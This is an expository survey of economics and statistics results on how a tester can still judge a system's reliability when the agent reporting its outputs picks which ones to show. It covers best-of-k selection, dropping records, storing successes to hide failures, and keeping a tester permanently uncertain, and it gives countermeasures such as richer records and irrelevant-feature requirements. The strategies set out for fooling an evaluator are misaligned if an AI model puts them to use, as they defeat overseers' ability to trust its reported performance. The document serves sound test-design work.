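*The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) shows that the condition on the agent's preferences matters too. In its counterexample, the tester can give a low, middle or high reward. The good type of agent holds one document, and the bad type holds the same document plus a damaging one. Without commitment, the bad type hides the damaging document because the tester would respond to it with the low reward, and the best the tester can do is treat everyone alike. With commitment, she can promise the middle reward to anyone who shows the damaging document, and offer everyone else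 a lottery that gives the high reward three times in four and the low reward otherwise. The good type prefers the lottery to the middle reward, while the bad type is indifferent and can be expected to show the damaging document. When 40% of agents are good, this raises the tester's average payoff from 1.45 to 1.55. The scheme depends on a promise that she would rather break once she has seen the damaging document, and on the two types valuing the middle reward differently. If the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, and the agent always wants acceptance, the tester has no such difference to use.

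The tester of a system is therefore close to the best case for the theorem. *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the theorem to agents that must gather their evidence. In its model, an agent who knows its own type chooses among ways of gathering evidence, whose results are partly random, and then decides which result to show. Its example is an entrepreneur who tests a prototype and takes selected results to investors, but the model also fits a developer that runs several trials and reports one. The tester still gains nothing from commitment, under stronger assumptions about her preferences than the original theorem requires. With only two possible decisions, such as accept and reject, those assumptions do not restrict her preferences.

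However, the theorem compares the best binding rule with the tester's best equilibrium, which she may not reach. Jiang points out that a disclosure game can also have an equilibrium in which the agent never shows anything, because the tester would take any partial disclosure as a sign that the agent is hiding worse evidence. The tester then relies on her initial beliefs. Announcing a rule can still be useful, because agents then know which equilibrium to expect.

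### Imitating a better system with selected data

Dye's agent holds at most one piece of evidence, but a developer usually holds thousands of outputs and can leave out any of them. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, works out what a sceptical reader can infer from such a selection when the data are genuine but the reader does not know how many the agent started with. Gao finds that the agent in effect claims a certain quality for its system, possibly higher than the true one, and discloses a selection of data that looks exactly like the natural output of a system of that quality.

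One of Gao's examples is an algorithm that predicts rain. A good algorithm correctly predicts a dry day in 60% of its records and gives a false alarm in 10%. For a bad one, the figures are 40% and 30%. Both correctly predict rain in 20% of records and miss it in 10%. Suppose an agent with the bad algorithm has 1,500 records, made up of 600 correct dry forecasts, 300 correct rain forecasts, 450 false alarms and 150 misses. It can submit all 600 correct dry forecasts, 200 correct rain forecasts, 100 false alarms and 100 misses. These 1,000 records have exactly the same proportions as a good algorithm's records, and nothing in them shows that the agent removed 500 others.

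The agent needs 1.5 times as much data as an honest agent with a good algorithm, because the good algorithm produces correct dry forecasts 1.5 times as often. Gao calls this ratio the distinguishability factor. In general, it is the largest ratio, across all kinds of outcome, of an outcome's frequency under the better system to its frequency under the worse one. With a large dataset, the two systems' outputs affect how well selection works only through this factor.

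The reader can still learn from the amount of data, because discarding records leaves fewer to submit. Suppose she starts with even odds that the algorithm is good, and believes that the agent has up to 3,000 records, most probably around 1,500, with the probability falling evenly on both sides. Even with 3,000 records, an agent with a bad algorithm can submit at most 2,000 that look good, so a larger submission convinces her that the algorithm is good. A submission of 1,500 raises her belief that it is good to 57%. But if she receives fewer than 1,000 records, her belief falls to 31%, however good they look, because an agent with a bad algorithm is more likely to submit so few.

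An honest agent with a good algorithm and 900 records therefore makes the reader more pessimistic by showing her all 900. Gao finds that, in general, selective disclosure helps agents with plenty of data and a poor system, and hurts agents with little data and a good system, who disclose everything and still face suspicion. The more data the reader expects agents to hold, the more sceptical she is of any given submission.

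With three grades of algorithm, a worse one can even get the better verdict. Gao adds a medium algorithm that misses rain in only 5% of its records, half as often as the good one. To imitate the good algorithm, the medium algorithm's agent needs misses in 10% of the records it submits, so it can submit only half of what it holds. An agent with the bad algorithm can submit two-thirds, so if both agents hold the maximum amount of data, the one with the bad algorithm makes the better impression.

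The reader comes closer to the truth as she becomes more certain how much data the agent started with, and if she knows the amount exactly, unravelling returns. How precisely she needs to know it depends on the distinguishability factor, which for the 1% and 10% failure rates is only 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. An agent with the 10% system can run 1,100 trials, obtain 990 successes and 110 failures, and discard 100 of the failures, leaving 1,000 records with the 1% system's proportions. A tester who relies on the amount of data to catch this has to know the number of trials to within about 10%.

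### Better evidence

The reader benefits from outcomes that good systems produce often and bad ones rarely, because the agent can't create more of them by leaving things out. Failures are useless to her if the agent can drop them, though they would be the most informative outcomes if it reported everything, because they are ten times as common in the bad system. Gao proves that the reader does better whenever the distinguishability factor rises, and that recording outcomes in finer detail never hurts her.

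Suppose that 12% of the tasks in a test are hard and both systems always succeed at the easy ones. The good system fails one hard task in 12 and the bad one fails ten in 12, which gives overall failure rates of 1% and 10%. If the record shows only "success" or "failure", the factor is 1.1. If it also shows whether the task was hard, successes on hard tasks make up 11% of the good system's records and 2% of the bad one's, and the factor is 5.5. To imitate 1,000 honest records, the agent with the bad system now has to run 5,500 trials instead of 1,100.

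The same reasoning explains why Zhang and colleagues found that selection helps a tester when high-quality work is rare and mostly comes from good agents. It also lets a tester specify a simpler record. Gao shows that when there are only two kinds of system to tell apart, the tester needs to track only the outcome with the highest ratio and can merge all the others. But more informative evidence only increases the number of trials that imitation takes. If an agent can run 5,500 trials without the tester suspecting, it can still produce the record of a good system.

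### What the reader has to know

All these results assume that the agent cannot forge evidence. In Grossman's model, when a claim about quality is too expensive to verify, the seller offers a warranty against something both sides can observe, such as a breakdown, so he loses money if he gives a false impression.

The reader also has to know what the agent wants, because silence suggests bad results only if an agent with good results would have disclosed them. A company may refuse to release its test logs because they contain trade secrets, whether or not the results are good. If the reader can't tell this motive from concealment of bad results, she faces the same problem as in Dye's model, with secrecy in place of missing evidence. The problem is smaller when the agent can prove the relevant fact separately. Gieczewski and Titova consider a seller who wants to reveal that his quality is high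 but would suffer from revealing a second, irrelevant trait. If sellers can prove their quality without revealing the other trait, those with high quality do so, and buyers learn what they need.

Knowing the agent's opportunities means knowing which omissions it can make, as well as how much evidence it has. Jiang's main example is a hedge fund that trades privately before it seeks investors. The manager can't delete individual weeks, but he can choose where the published record begins, and investors don't know when trading started. If his weekly returns were low, low, high, high, low and high, he can drop the first two weeks and show three high returns and one low. He can't remove the low return in the fifth week without also removing the two high ones before it. The manager has much less freedom than Gao's agent, but still enough to prevent full unravelling, because bad weeks may have come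 before any record he shows, however long it is.

An agent can gain little by selecting its evidence if it doesn't know what will impress the reader. Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, consider a patient who can tell a doctor only some of the many facts about himself. If he has no prior knowledge of which unusual facts bear on the diagnosis, even the most favourable selection changes the doctor's assessment very little on average when the number of facts is large. This result gives a tester little protection when the agent wants to report successes and knows exactly which outputs are successes.

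Finally, the reader has to be sceptical enough, and real readers often aren't. Gao (2024), in a revised version of the same paper, cites a laboratory study by Jin and colleagues in which receivers weren't suspicious enough about what senders had left out. Other experiments found that senders were more truthful than the theory predicts. Both tendencies seem to weaken with experience, which suggests that unravelling describes practised players better than beginners. A tester who sees many submissions may learn to be suspicious enough, but agents who submit often will also learn how much they can hide.

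When the agent runs two trials and reports the better one, a sceptical reader has difficulty correcting for the selection because no evidence is visibly missing. If some developers run one trial per report and others two, the honest developer of a 1% system, like Gao's agent with a good system and little data, reports everything it has and still looks like the developer of a 10% system that ran the extra trials. The honest developer could avoid suspicion by proving that it ran no other trials, for instance with a complete log that it could not have edited. If every developer could keep such a log at no cost, the tester could treat a missing log as a sign of a bad system, and the unravelling argument would apply to the logs.

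## How much selection a test can withstand

An agent that curates outputs may be able to make an unacceptable system look acceptable, as the ignorant forecaster can imitate an informed one, or it may fail, like the seller of poor goods, who can't imitate a seller of good ones. The result depends on how many outputs the agent can choose from and how much worse its system is than an acceptable one.

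Suppose the agent runs k new trials for each report, submits one of the k outputs and discards the rest. Then k measures its reporting flexibility, and k = 1 is honest reporting. We assume for now that the agent can't store unused outputs for later reports, because an agent that can is harder to deal with.

### Which reports the agent can produce

In *Distributions of random sets and random selections*, Artstein (1983) proved a theorem that gives all the probability distributions an element can have when someone picks it from a random set by any method. The theorem applies to the curating agent, with the batch of k outputs as the random set and the report as the chosen element.

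Let A be any class of outputs, such as failures. If a single output falls in A with probability P(A), at least one of k independent outputs does so with probability 1 − (1 − P(A))^k. Let Q(A) be the probability that a report falls in A. The agent can produce the report distribution Q exactly when

Q(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − P(A))^k for every class A.

The condition is necessary, since the agent can't report an output from A if its batch contains none. The harder part is proving that the condition is also sufficient. Artstein does this by extending the marriage problem, in which each woman wants to marry a man she already knows. Hall's theorem says that all the women can do so if every group of them knows, between them, at least as many men as there are women in the group. Similarly, the agent can fill its quota of every kind of report if, for each class of reports, enough batches contain an output from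 that class.

Checking the outcomes one at a time is not enough. Suppose a system's outputs are excellent 20% of the time, adequate 30% and bad 50%, and the agent reports one output from each pair. It can make up to 36% of its reports excellent, or up to 51% of them adequate. It can't do both, because that would leave only 13% of reports bad, and both outputs are bad in 25% of pairs.

If outputs either pass or fail, a system with failure rate p can show any failure rate from p^k to 1 − (1 − p)^k. Bird and Frug found this range for k = 2.

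### When a test exists

Given enough reports, the tester can tell two systems apart if and only if the agent with the acceptable system can produce some report distribution that the agent with the unacceptable one cannot. If there is no such distribution, the second agent can copy any distribution the first produces and so pass every test at least as often. If there is one, Artstein's theorem implies that reports in some class A occur more often under it than the unacceptable system allows. The tester can then count the reports in A and set her pass mark between the two rates.

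Zhang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in their paper on strategically transformed samples. In each round, their agent receives a sample and converts it into a signal from a fixed set allowed for that sample. The curating agent fits this model if each batch of k outputs counts as one sample and the reported output counts as the signal. The good type first chooses a distribution of signals, and the bad type then matches it as closely as it can. The remaining distance equals the largest gap, across all classes of signals, between how often the good type can send a signal from the class and how often the bad type can. A test exists if and only if this distance is greater than zero.

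In this model, the bad agent gains nothing by adapting to its earlier reports. It can change its strategy after every round, but each round brings a new sample, so its chance of being able to send a signal from A is always the same.

If both agents curate with the same k, the tester's condition is easy to meet. Whenever the acceptable system produces some class of outputs more often than the unacceptable one, its agent can also report that class more often. The tester can therefore distinguish any two systems that differ, however large k is, but may need an enormous number of reports. The condition is much harder to meet if the agent with the acceptable system reports honestly, because the other agent then has only one report distribution to imitate.

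### When the acceptable system reports honestly

Suppose the acceptable system fails 1% of the time and its agent reports every outcome. An unacceptable system that fails with probability b can show a failure rate as low as b^k, so the tester can tell the two apart only if b^k is greater than 1%. These figures are calculated from Artstein's condition, not taken from published results.

If b is 10%, the test works only for k = 1, because with two outputs per report the unacceptable system's visible failure rate is exactly 1%. If b is 30%, the visible rate is 9% for k = 2, 2.7% for k = 3 and 0.8% for k = 4, so the test works up to k = 3. If b is 50%, the test works up to k = 6, where the visible rate is 1.6%, and fails at k = 7, where it is 0.8%.

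The same condition gives the safety margin the tester needs for a given k. If the agent can pick from 5 outputs, the tester can promise to catch only systems that fail more than 40% of the time. With 10 outputs the figure is 63%, and with 20 it is 79%. The tester needs only an upper limit on k. A test designed for a choice of three outputs also works if the agent has a choice of two, and it accepts good systems whether or not their agents curate.

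Close to the limit, the test needs a very large number of trials, because the visible failure rates are close together. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (Wang, 2026) calculates the expected number of trials for honest tests in which the tester may stop as soon as she has enough evidence. For a small error probability δ, it is about log(1/δ) times a factor that depends on the two failure rates. For 1% against 50%, the factor is less than 2. If the agent picks from six outputs, the tester has to distinguish 1% from 1.6%, and the factor rises to about 850.

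The tester can withstand more selection if the reports contain more detail. In the earlier example where the record also shows whether a task was hard, successes on hard tasks make up 11% of the good system's outputs and 2% of the bad one's. An agent with the bad system can raise its share to 4% by choosing each report from two outputs, and to 9.6% by choosing from five, which is still below the 11% that an honest agent with the good system would show. It needs six outputs per report to imitate the honest record completely. Recording difficulty therefore raises the limit from one output per report to five.

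An outcome is at most k times as likely to appear among k outputs as in a single one, which gives a quick way to check a test. If an honest acceptable system produces some outcome more than k times as often as the unacceptable system does, the unacceptable system can't hide the difference by selecting from k outputs. In this example the ratio is 5.5, which is Gao's distinguishability factor. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. When the unacceptable system fails 30% of the time, successes are only 1.4 times as common in the acceptable one, but the test still withstands selection from three outputs.

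### When both sides curate

If the agent with the acceptable system also picks the best of k outputs, its reported failure rate falls from 1% to 0.01^k, while the 10% system's falls to 0.1^k. The tester can then require n reports with no failures. To catch the 10% system with 95% probability, she needs (1 − 0.1^k)^n to be at most 5%, so n must be at least about 3/0.1^k.

| Outputs per report | Reports needed, with no failure | 1% system passes if its agent curates | 1% system passes if its agent is honest |
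|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 299 | 97% | 5% |
| 3 | 2,995 | 99.7% | practically never |

Each extra output that the agent can choose from per report makes the required test ten times longer. With each increase, a good system whose agent also selects becomes more likely to pass, because selection reduces its failure rate even faster than the bad system's. But honest agents remain at a disadvantage. An honest agent whose system fails 1% of the time passes the 299-report test only about 5% of the time. Changing the pass mark would not help, because its reports are statistically indistinguishable from those of an agent that picks from two outputs of a system that fails 10% of the time.

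The two agents may also have different numbers of outputs to choose from. If the agent with the acceptable system picks each report from j outputs and the other picks from k, counting failures works as long as 0.01^j is smaller than 0.1^k, which means k must be less than twice j. In general, k/j must be less than the logarithm of the acceptable failure rate divided by the logarithm of the unacceptable one. For rates of 1% and 30%, counting failures works until the agent with the worse system has almost four times as many outputs per report as the other.

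Zhang and colleagues also give a general bound on the number of reports. If the good type can send signals from some class more often than the bad type can, by a margin ε, then 2 ln(1/δ)/ε² reports are enough to keep both error probabilities below δ. For the 1% and 10% systems with k = 2, ε is just under 0.01, so the bound is about 61,000 reports for error probabilities of 5%, compared with 299 for the test that allows no failures. The bound is much larger because it also covers cases where the reported rates are near 50% and chance variation is greatest. They prove that in such cases the number of reports must grow as 1/ε².

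Selection does not always reduce the information in a report. If the two systems fail 50% and 70% of the time, their visible failure rates differ by 20 percentage points under honest reporting, 24 points with a choice of two and 22 points with a choice of three. With a choice of ten, the difference is below 3 points because both agents can nearly always find a success. Zhang and colleagues found that selection helped the tester in an example with success rates of 5% and 0.5%. They used a choice of 50, which is also the number that gives the largest difference in visible failure rates for those two systems.

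### Asking for an irrelevant detail

When the agent has too many outputs to choose from, the tester can narrow the choice by adding a requirement unrelated to quality. In their paper on strategically selected samples, Zhang and colleagues describe a scout who has time to watch only one clip of a basketball player. Even a mediocre player can supply a clip of a three-point shot. But if the scout also requires that a girl be eating popcorn in the background, only players who often make three-point shots are likely to have a suitable clip.

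They apply this to their example in which selection hurts the tester. There, a bad agent with 50 samples and a 5% success rate passes 92% of the time. If the tester accepts only successes that have an irrelevant feature found in one sample in twenty, the bad agent passes 12% of the time, while the good agent, with a 95% success rate, still passes more than 90% of the time.

The gain can be very large when the agent picks each report from many outputs. When it picks from ten, the test that allows no failures would need about 30 billion reports to catch the 10% system. If the tester instead counts only successes with a feature that one output in ten has, an agent with a 1% system can supply such a success in 64.7% of its reports, and an agent with a 10% system can do so in 61.1%. About 1,900 reports are enough to tell these rates apart with a 5% chance of each kind of error.

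This shorter test depends much more on how many outputs each agent has. If the agent with the 10% system picks from twelve outputs instead of ten, it can supply the feature in 67.8% of its reports and does better than its rival. The test without failures would still work then, and would keep working until the second agent had twice as many outputs as the first. An honest agent with a 1% system also fails the shorter test, because only about 10% of its reports happen to have the feature.

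Zhang and colleagues also work out what the tester can achieve when the pool of samples is very large. The result depends on r, the ratio that Gao calls the distinguishability factor. If the tester sees one sample and accepts the good type with probability p_g, she must accept the bad type with probability at least p_b, where 1 − p_b = (1 − p_g)^(1/r). For success rates of 95% and 5%, r is 19, and a tester who accepts the good type 95% of the time must accept the bad type at least about 15% of the time. For the 1% and 10% systems, r is only 1.1, and the minimum rises to 93%.

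With m submitted samples, her error probability is at most exp(−½(1 − 1/√r)²m). She achieves this by making qualifying samples so rare that the good agent will probably have at least m in its pool and the bad agent will probably have fewer. For the 1% and 10% systems, about 2,800 samples guarantee an error probability below 5%. If the record also shows which tasks were hard, r rises to 5.5 and 19 samples are enough. Neither number depends on pool size, but both agents' pools must be the same size, and the tester must know that size to decide how rare to make qualifying samples.

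The feature must also be unrelated to quality, and the agent must be unable to produce it on demand. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing the requirement shortly before the decision, so that nobody tailors their work to it.

Asking the agent for its best outputs is not always most effective. In one of their examples, the agent chooses two of three samples to submit. A good agent produces grade 1 work 10% of the time and grade 2 work 90% of the time, while a bad one produces grade 0 work 80% of the time and gr 1 and grade 2 work 10% of the time each. If the tester accepts any two samples above grade 0, a good agent always passes and a bad one passes 10.4% of the time. If she requires two samples of the same grade above 0, a good agent still always passes, because among three samples of two grades at least two must match, but a bad one passes only 5.6% of the time.

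The request becomes more complicated if unacceptable systems can be bad in different ways. In an example from the paper on transformed samples, a university wants to hire a strong applied researcher, who must distinguish herself from a strong theorist and from a weaker applied researcher. She can outdo the theorist by sending most of her work to an applied conference, and the weaker applied researcher by sending more than half to a theoretical one. She can't do both in the same year, so she alternates between them from year to year. For ℓ bad types, Zhang and colleagues' bound on the number of rounds grows slightly faster than ℓ. They also prove that deciding whether a test exists can be computationally intractable, even with one good type and one bad type.

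Both difficulties shrink if the agent can only remove information, for instance by cropping a video or leaving out outputs. The tester can then design a rule under which showing everything is the agent's best strategy, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of types. The agent that picks one output from k doesn't fit this case, because it can't show the whole batch. If each report could include all k outputs, an honest agent with a good system would no longer be at a disadvantage.

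### When the best results are more informative than random ones

Pass-or-fail outcomes suit the curating agent, because once it has found a success, neither it nor its rival can do better. Numerical scores can have quite different effects. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a reader who sees n random results with one who sees the n highest of k. Each result is the true quality plus random noise, and the reader knows k and allows for it.

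With normally distributed noise, selection always helps the tester. Suppose two systems differ in average score by one standard deviation, and the tester sees one score and sets her cut-off so that she is equally likely to mistake either system for the other. She is wrong 31% of the time if the score is chosen at random, 19% if it is the best of 10, and 12% if it is the best of 100. The best of many normal scores is higher than a typical score, but it varies less from one batch to the next, so the difference between the systems is easier to detect.

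With exponential noise, selection always harms the tester. Exponential noise is never negative, so a system can't score below its true quality, and a tester who sees a score below the good system's quality knows it came from the bad one. The agent removes these low scores when it picks the best. In the same comparison of two systems one standard deviation apart, the tester is wrong 27% of the time with a random score and 33% with the best of 10.

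The boundary between the two cases is the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model extreme values such as the highest flood in a century. The best of k Gumbel scores has the same distribution as a single score shifted up by log k. The reader can subtract log k and learn exactly as much as from a random score. For a single reported score, Di Tillio and colleagues prove that selection helps the reader if the noise has, in a precise sense, a thinner upper tail than the Gumbel distribution, and hurts her if it has a thicker one.

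They also find that, as k grows without limit, the reader learns the true quality perfectly if and only if the noise has an unbounded hazard rate. This roughly means that the higher a score already is, the less likely it is to be even slightly higher. Normal noise satisfies this condition. Logistic noise looks similar but has a thicker tail and does not satisfy it, so selection helps the reader but leaves her with some uncertainty however large k is.

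Showing a reader the best results and showing her the worst can't both be less useful to her than showing random ones. If someone draws two results and tosses a coin to decide whether to show her the better or the worse, without telling her which it is, she in effect sees a random result. Telling her which it is can only help, so at least one of the two kinds of selection must be no worse for her than a random draw. In the pass-or-fail example, a tester who saw the worse of two outputs would compare failure rates of 2% and 19%, and would need only about half as many reports as with honest reporting. But an agent that wants to be accepted would not choose to report the worse output.

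Examiners use selection deliberately in the French *agrégation*, an exam for teaching posts, where candidates draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer. According to Di Tillio and colleagues, this choice has the same effect as picking the higher of two scores, so whether it makes the exam more informative depends on how performance is distributed.

These results can still hold when the agent chooses k in secret. Di Tillio and colleagues consider a sender who pays for each extra trial and a reader who can't see how many trials he ran. Since she knows his costs and motives, she can work out how many he will run. With Gumbel noise, the extra trials do not change her decision on average, but the sender still pays for them because running fewer would make him look worse than he is. With normal noise and cheap enough trials, one selected result can be worth more to her than any number of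 random ones she would be willing to pay to read. It can even be better for her than the complete disclosure that unravelling would produce, because she would have to pay to read everything.

This argument assumes that all senders face the same costs, so those with good systems run as many trials as those with bad ones. It doesn't help a tester who faces developers with different budgets and can't tell whose budget is larger. Suppose that noise is normal and one developer's system averages one standard deviation below its rival's. If that developer reports the best of five trials and its rival reports the result of a single trial, the weaker system will score slightly higher on average, because the best of five averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

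## When reports can depend on earlier reports

An agent that reports many times can watch how the tester reacts and change what it selects. It may also be able to hold back a good output today and submit it next month. Adapting the selection can be a very effective way to manage the tester's beliefs, but it does not widen the range of reports the agent can produce as long as every report comes from fresh outputs. Storing outputs widens that range and defeats tests that would otherwise withstand a good deal of selection.

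### Winning acceptance and then giving nothing away

Bird and Frug work out how an agent should adapt if it wants its system accepted as often as possible. The agent knows whether the system is good or bad, and in each period it again reports one of two outcomes. The tester then revises her belief and accepts the system for that period if her probability that it is good is above a certain threshold or equal to it. She knows how each kind of agent would behave, so she takes into account that the reports are selected.

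The agents can keep her uncertain forever only if the good and bad systems can show the same success rate. If the systems succeed with probabilities θ_G and θ_B, this requires

θ_G² ≤ 1 − (1 − θ_B)².

The left side is the lowest success rate the agent with the good system can show, and the right side is the highest the agent with the bad system can show. Bird and Frug call this condition Keeping in the Dark. The 1% and 10% systems satisfy it, since 98.01% is less than 99%.

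Suppose the tester starts out 50% confident that the system is good and accepts it when she is at least 60% confident. At first, both agents report the better of their two outcomes. Each reported success then multiplies the odds that the system is good by 1.01, and each reported failure divides them by 100. After 41 successes in a row, her confidence reaches 60% and she begins to accept. From then on, the agent with the good system always reports its first outcome, while the agent with the bad system still reports the better of two. Both agents now report failures 1% of the time, so she learns nothing more and keeps accepting.

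With the good system, the agent always reaches 60% eventually. With the bad one, it does so about 66% of the time, which is close to the most that any evidence could achieve. If the tester's beliefs are correct, at least 60% of the systems she accepts are good. Half of all systems are good, so she can accept at most two-thirds of the bad ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow derived this limit for a sender that can design any experiment and commits to it before learning the truth. The agent here nearly reaches the limit with two ordinary trials per period and no commitment.

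The agents use history here only to decide when to stop making informative reports. If both had kept reporting the better outcome, the tester would have learned the truth. The agent with the good system has no reason to keep doing so, because the tester already accepts that system in every period.

When each report carries more information, the agents have to control the tester's belief more carefully. Suppose the good system succeeds 80% of the time and the bad one 50%. A reported success now multiplies the odds by 1.28, so the tester's belief can jump from just under the 60% threshold to almost 66%. The excess is wasted, because the bad system could be accepted more often if her belief stopped at 60%. To avoid this, the agent with the good system sometimes reports a failure when it has one success and one failure. The agent picks the probability of doing so such that, after a reported success,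 one more would bring her belief to exactly 60%.

An agent that wants acceptance soon would normally hide a failure if it could. In the equilibrium, reporting a success therefore has a drawback too, because the agent must then wait through some periods in which its reports carry no information and the tester rejects it. Repeating this device can bring the outcome arbitrarily close to the Kamenica–Gentzkow limit, unless the tester starts within one success of accepting (between 54% and 60% in this example). Bird and Frug prove that no equilibrium comes close to the limit in that case.

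A tester who sees one random trial per period always learns the truth eventually. If the agents can choose which of two trials to report, whether she learns it can depend on a sharp threshold in the bad system's failure rate. When the good system fails 1% of the time, that threshold is 14.1%. If the bad system fails 15% of the time, she still always learns the truth, whatever the agents do, but if it fails 14% of the time, they can prevent her from ever learning it. The threshold would be 10% if the agent with the good system reported honestly. It is higher because that agent is willing to make its own record look worse, which it would not do if the tester had announced a rule that rewarded a better record.

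### When the agent has to learn as well

A developer may not know how good its own system is. In Bird and Frug's model of this problem, a politician wants to find out which of two reforms, green or blue, is right, and a bureaucrat wants neither reform. Both initially think the two reforms are equally likely to be right. Each period the bureaucrat sees two signals, each correct 60% of the time, and must pass one on to the politician.

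At the start he cannot prevent the politician from learning. Both signals favour green in 36% of periods if green is right and in 16% if blue is right, and in those periods he has to report green. The signals disagree in 48% of periods. To cancel the 20-point difference, he would have to report green in those periods about 42 percentage points more often when blue is right than when green is right. He can do this by always reporting the colour he thinks is wrong, but only if his guess is correct at least 71% of the time.

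He gets that knowledge from his past signals. Each period he sees one signal that the politician does not, and after seven periods the majority of these withheld signals is right just over 71% of the time. With five or six signals, it is right only 68% of the time. He therefore reports a random signal in each of the first seven periods, then keeps her from learning anything more. Even if all seven reports agree, she will be only 94.5% sure, so if she requires 95%, she never acts. The strategy works whenever the signals are less than about 70.7% accurate. If they are 80% accurate, she learns the truth whatever he does.

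### The general condition for learning

Bird and Frug's main theorem covers many other kinds of manipulation. As in Zhang and colleagues' model, a rule specifies which reports the agent may submit for each possible sample. The rule can let the agent pick one output from several, drop an outlier before averaging, or occasionally invent a result. For each type of system, the rule determines the reachable reports, meaning all the report distributions its agent can produce.

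If the sets of reachable reports for different types have no distribution in common, the tester learns the truth in the long run, even if the agent's choices depend on everything that has happened so far. This is the manipulation-proof law of large numbers, which Bird and Frug also derive in a revised version of August 2026. Under the ordinary law of large numbers, the frequencies in an independent sample settle at their true values. An adapting agent's frequencies may never settle, but they end up close to the set of reachable reports. If the agent switches between two ways of selecting, its long-run frequencies are an average of what each would produce, and the set contains all such averages. Two disjoint sets of this kind have a gap between them, and the tester can place her cut-off there.

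If the sets overlap in more than one point, the agents can produce almost any pattern of long-run beliefs that averages out to the tester's initial belief. The proof uses report frequencies as labels. The agents with the 1% and 10% systems can both show any failure rate from 1% to 1.99%. Suppose the agent with the good system always shows 1.2%, while the agent with the bad system shows 1.2% with probability two-thirds and 1.6% otherwise. A tester who starts at 50% and sees 1.2% in the long run will believe there is a 60% chance that the system is good. If she sees 1.6%, she will know that it is bad. The agents can produce other beliefs by changing these probabilities.

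This construction assumes the agents stick to their strategies. An agent with a bad system would rather show 1.2% than the 1.6% it is supposed to show, which is why the equilibrium with repeated acceptance needed waiting periods. If the sets touch at a single point, the labelling method fails, but Bird and Frug describe a more complicated strategy that works for the two-trial model.

The gap between the types matters only because it determines whether the sets overlap. In one of the paper's examples, three systems succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and the agent again reports one of two outcomes. The agent can produce reported success rates from 4% to 36% with the weakest system, 25% to 75% with the middle one, and 64% to 96% with the strongest. The tester can always distinguish the weakest from the strongest, but the middle system's range overlaps both of the others. She can therefore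 issue a valid certificate if she treats the middle system as part of her safety margin.

The tester also has to compare the whole distribution of reports in each state, not just their average. Bird and Frug consider an agent that draws three numbers, each −2, 0 or 2, discards one and reports the average of the other two. High numbers are more common if the state is positive, and low ones if it is negative. If 2 has a probability of about 47% in the positive state and 19% in the negative, and the agent always discards the number that best fits the true state, its reports average zero in both states. The distributions of reports still differ, so an attentive tester learns the state. If the probabilities are 44% and 22%, the agent can make the distributions match too by randomising which number it discards.

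### Why history does not help with fresh outputs

Bird and Frug's theorem concerns the very long run, so the agent may still be able to slow the tester down. To bound what it can do in a fixed number of reports, she can start from the one-round condition. If a system fails with probability b and each report comes from k fresh outputs, the next report will be a failure with probability at least b^k, whatever the agent has seen or reported before.

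Martingales are the general tool for turning a limit on each round into a limit on the total. A martingale is a running total whose next change averages zero, whatever has happened so far. A gambler's winnings from fair bets are an example, even if he chooses each stake after seeing the earlier results. Here, the tester can construct a martingale by adding 1 for every reported failure and subtracting, for every report, its probability of being a failure given the past. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the probability that this total divided by n is below −ε after n reports is at most exp(−2nε²).

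Each probability she subtracts is at least b^k, so the share of failures among the reports falls below b^k − ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). This bound holds whatever strategy the agent uses. The same argument limits how often the agent can report an output from any other class.

For a system that fails 30% of the time and an agent that picks from three outputs, b^k is 2.7%. If the tester puts her cut-off halfway between this and the 1% of an honest acceptable system, the inequality guarantees error probabilities below 5% with about 21,000 reports. The inequality is very conservative because it allows for the large scatter of rates near 50%. When trials are independent, she needs fewer reports if she counts the batches in which every output fails. The agent cannot influence their number, and an ordinary binomial calculation applies. If she takes 750 reports and allows 12 failures,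 both error probabilities are below 5%. The martingale bound is useful when the system changes over time, as long as its chance of failing a whole batch never drops below a known level.

### Storing successes for later

The bound no longer holds if the agent can store outputs. Suppose the 10% system runs two trials per round and the agent keeps any success it does not need. When both trials succeed (probability 0.81), the agent reports one success and stores the other. When only one succeeds (probability 0.18), the agent reports it and the stock stays the same. When both fail (probability 0.01), the agent reports a stored success if it has one. It has to report a failure only if both trials fail while the stock is empty.

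Let h be the probability that a stock of a given size ever falls by one. It can fall at once, stay where it is and fall later, or rise by one and then have to fall twice, so

h = 0.01 + 0.18h + 0.81h².

The relevant solution is h = 1/81, so an agent that starts with no stock has a 1.2% chance of ever reporting a failure. After each reported failure, it is back where it started, so the expected number of reported failures over an unlimited test is 1/81 + (1/81)² + … = 1/80, or 0.0125. Without storage, the same agent reports an average of one failure per 100 rounds for as long as the test lasts. These figures, like the others for stored outputs below, are original calculations. Bird and Frug's model excludes storage because each report has to come from that period's sample.

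If the failure rate p is below one half, the expected number of reported failures with two trials per round is p²/(1 − 2p). A system that fails 40% of the time would show fewer than one failure on average, however many reports the tester requested. With k trials per round, the system produces k(1 − p) successes per round on average, and the agent needs only one to report. If p is below 1 − 1/k, the agent's stock of unreported successes tends to grow, and the reported failure rate falls to zero in the long run.

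| Outputs per report | Highest failure rate that can pass for 1% with fresh outputs | Failure rates below this can look perfect with storage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% |
| 5 | 40% | 80% |
| 10 | 63% | 90% |
| 20 | 79% | 95% |

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality still holds, but it no longer protects the tester. Once the agent has a stock of unreported successes, its next report is a failure with probability zero instead of b^k. The only remaining limit on how many successes the agent can report is the number its system has produced.

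Storage also prevents the tester from distinguishing between two agents that both curate. If each agent reports the better of two fresh outputs, she can still tell the 1% system from the 10% system. If both agents also store successes, the agent with the 1% system has a 99.99% chance of never reporting a failure, and the agent with the 10% system has a 98.8% chance. She will therefore usually see only successes from either agent, however many reports she collects.

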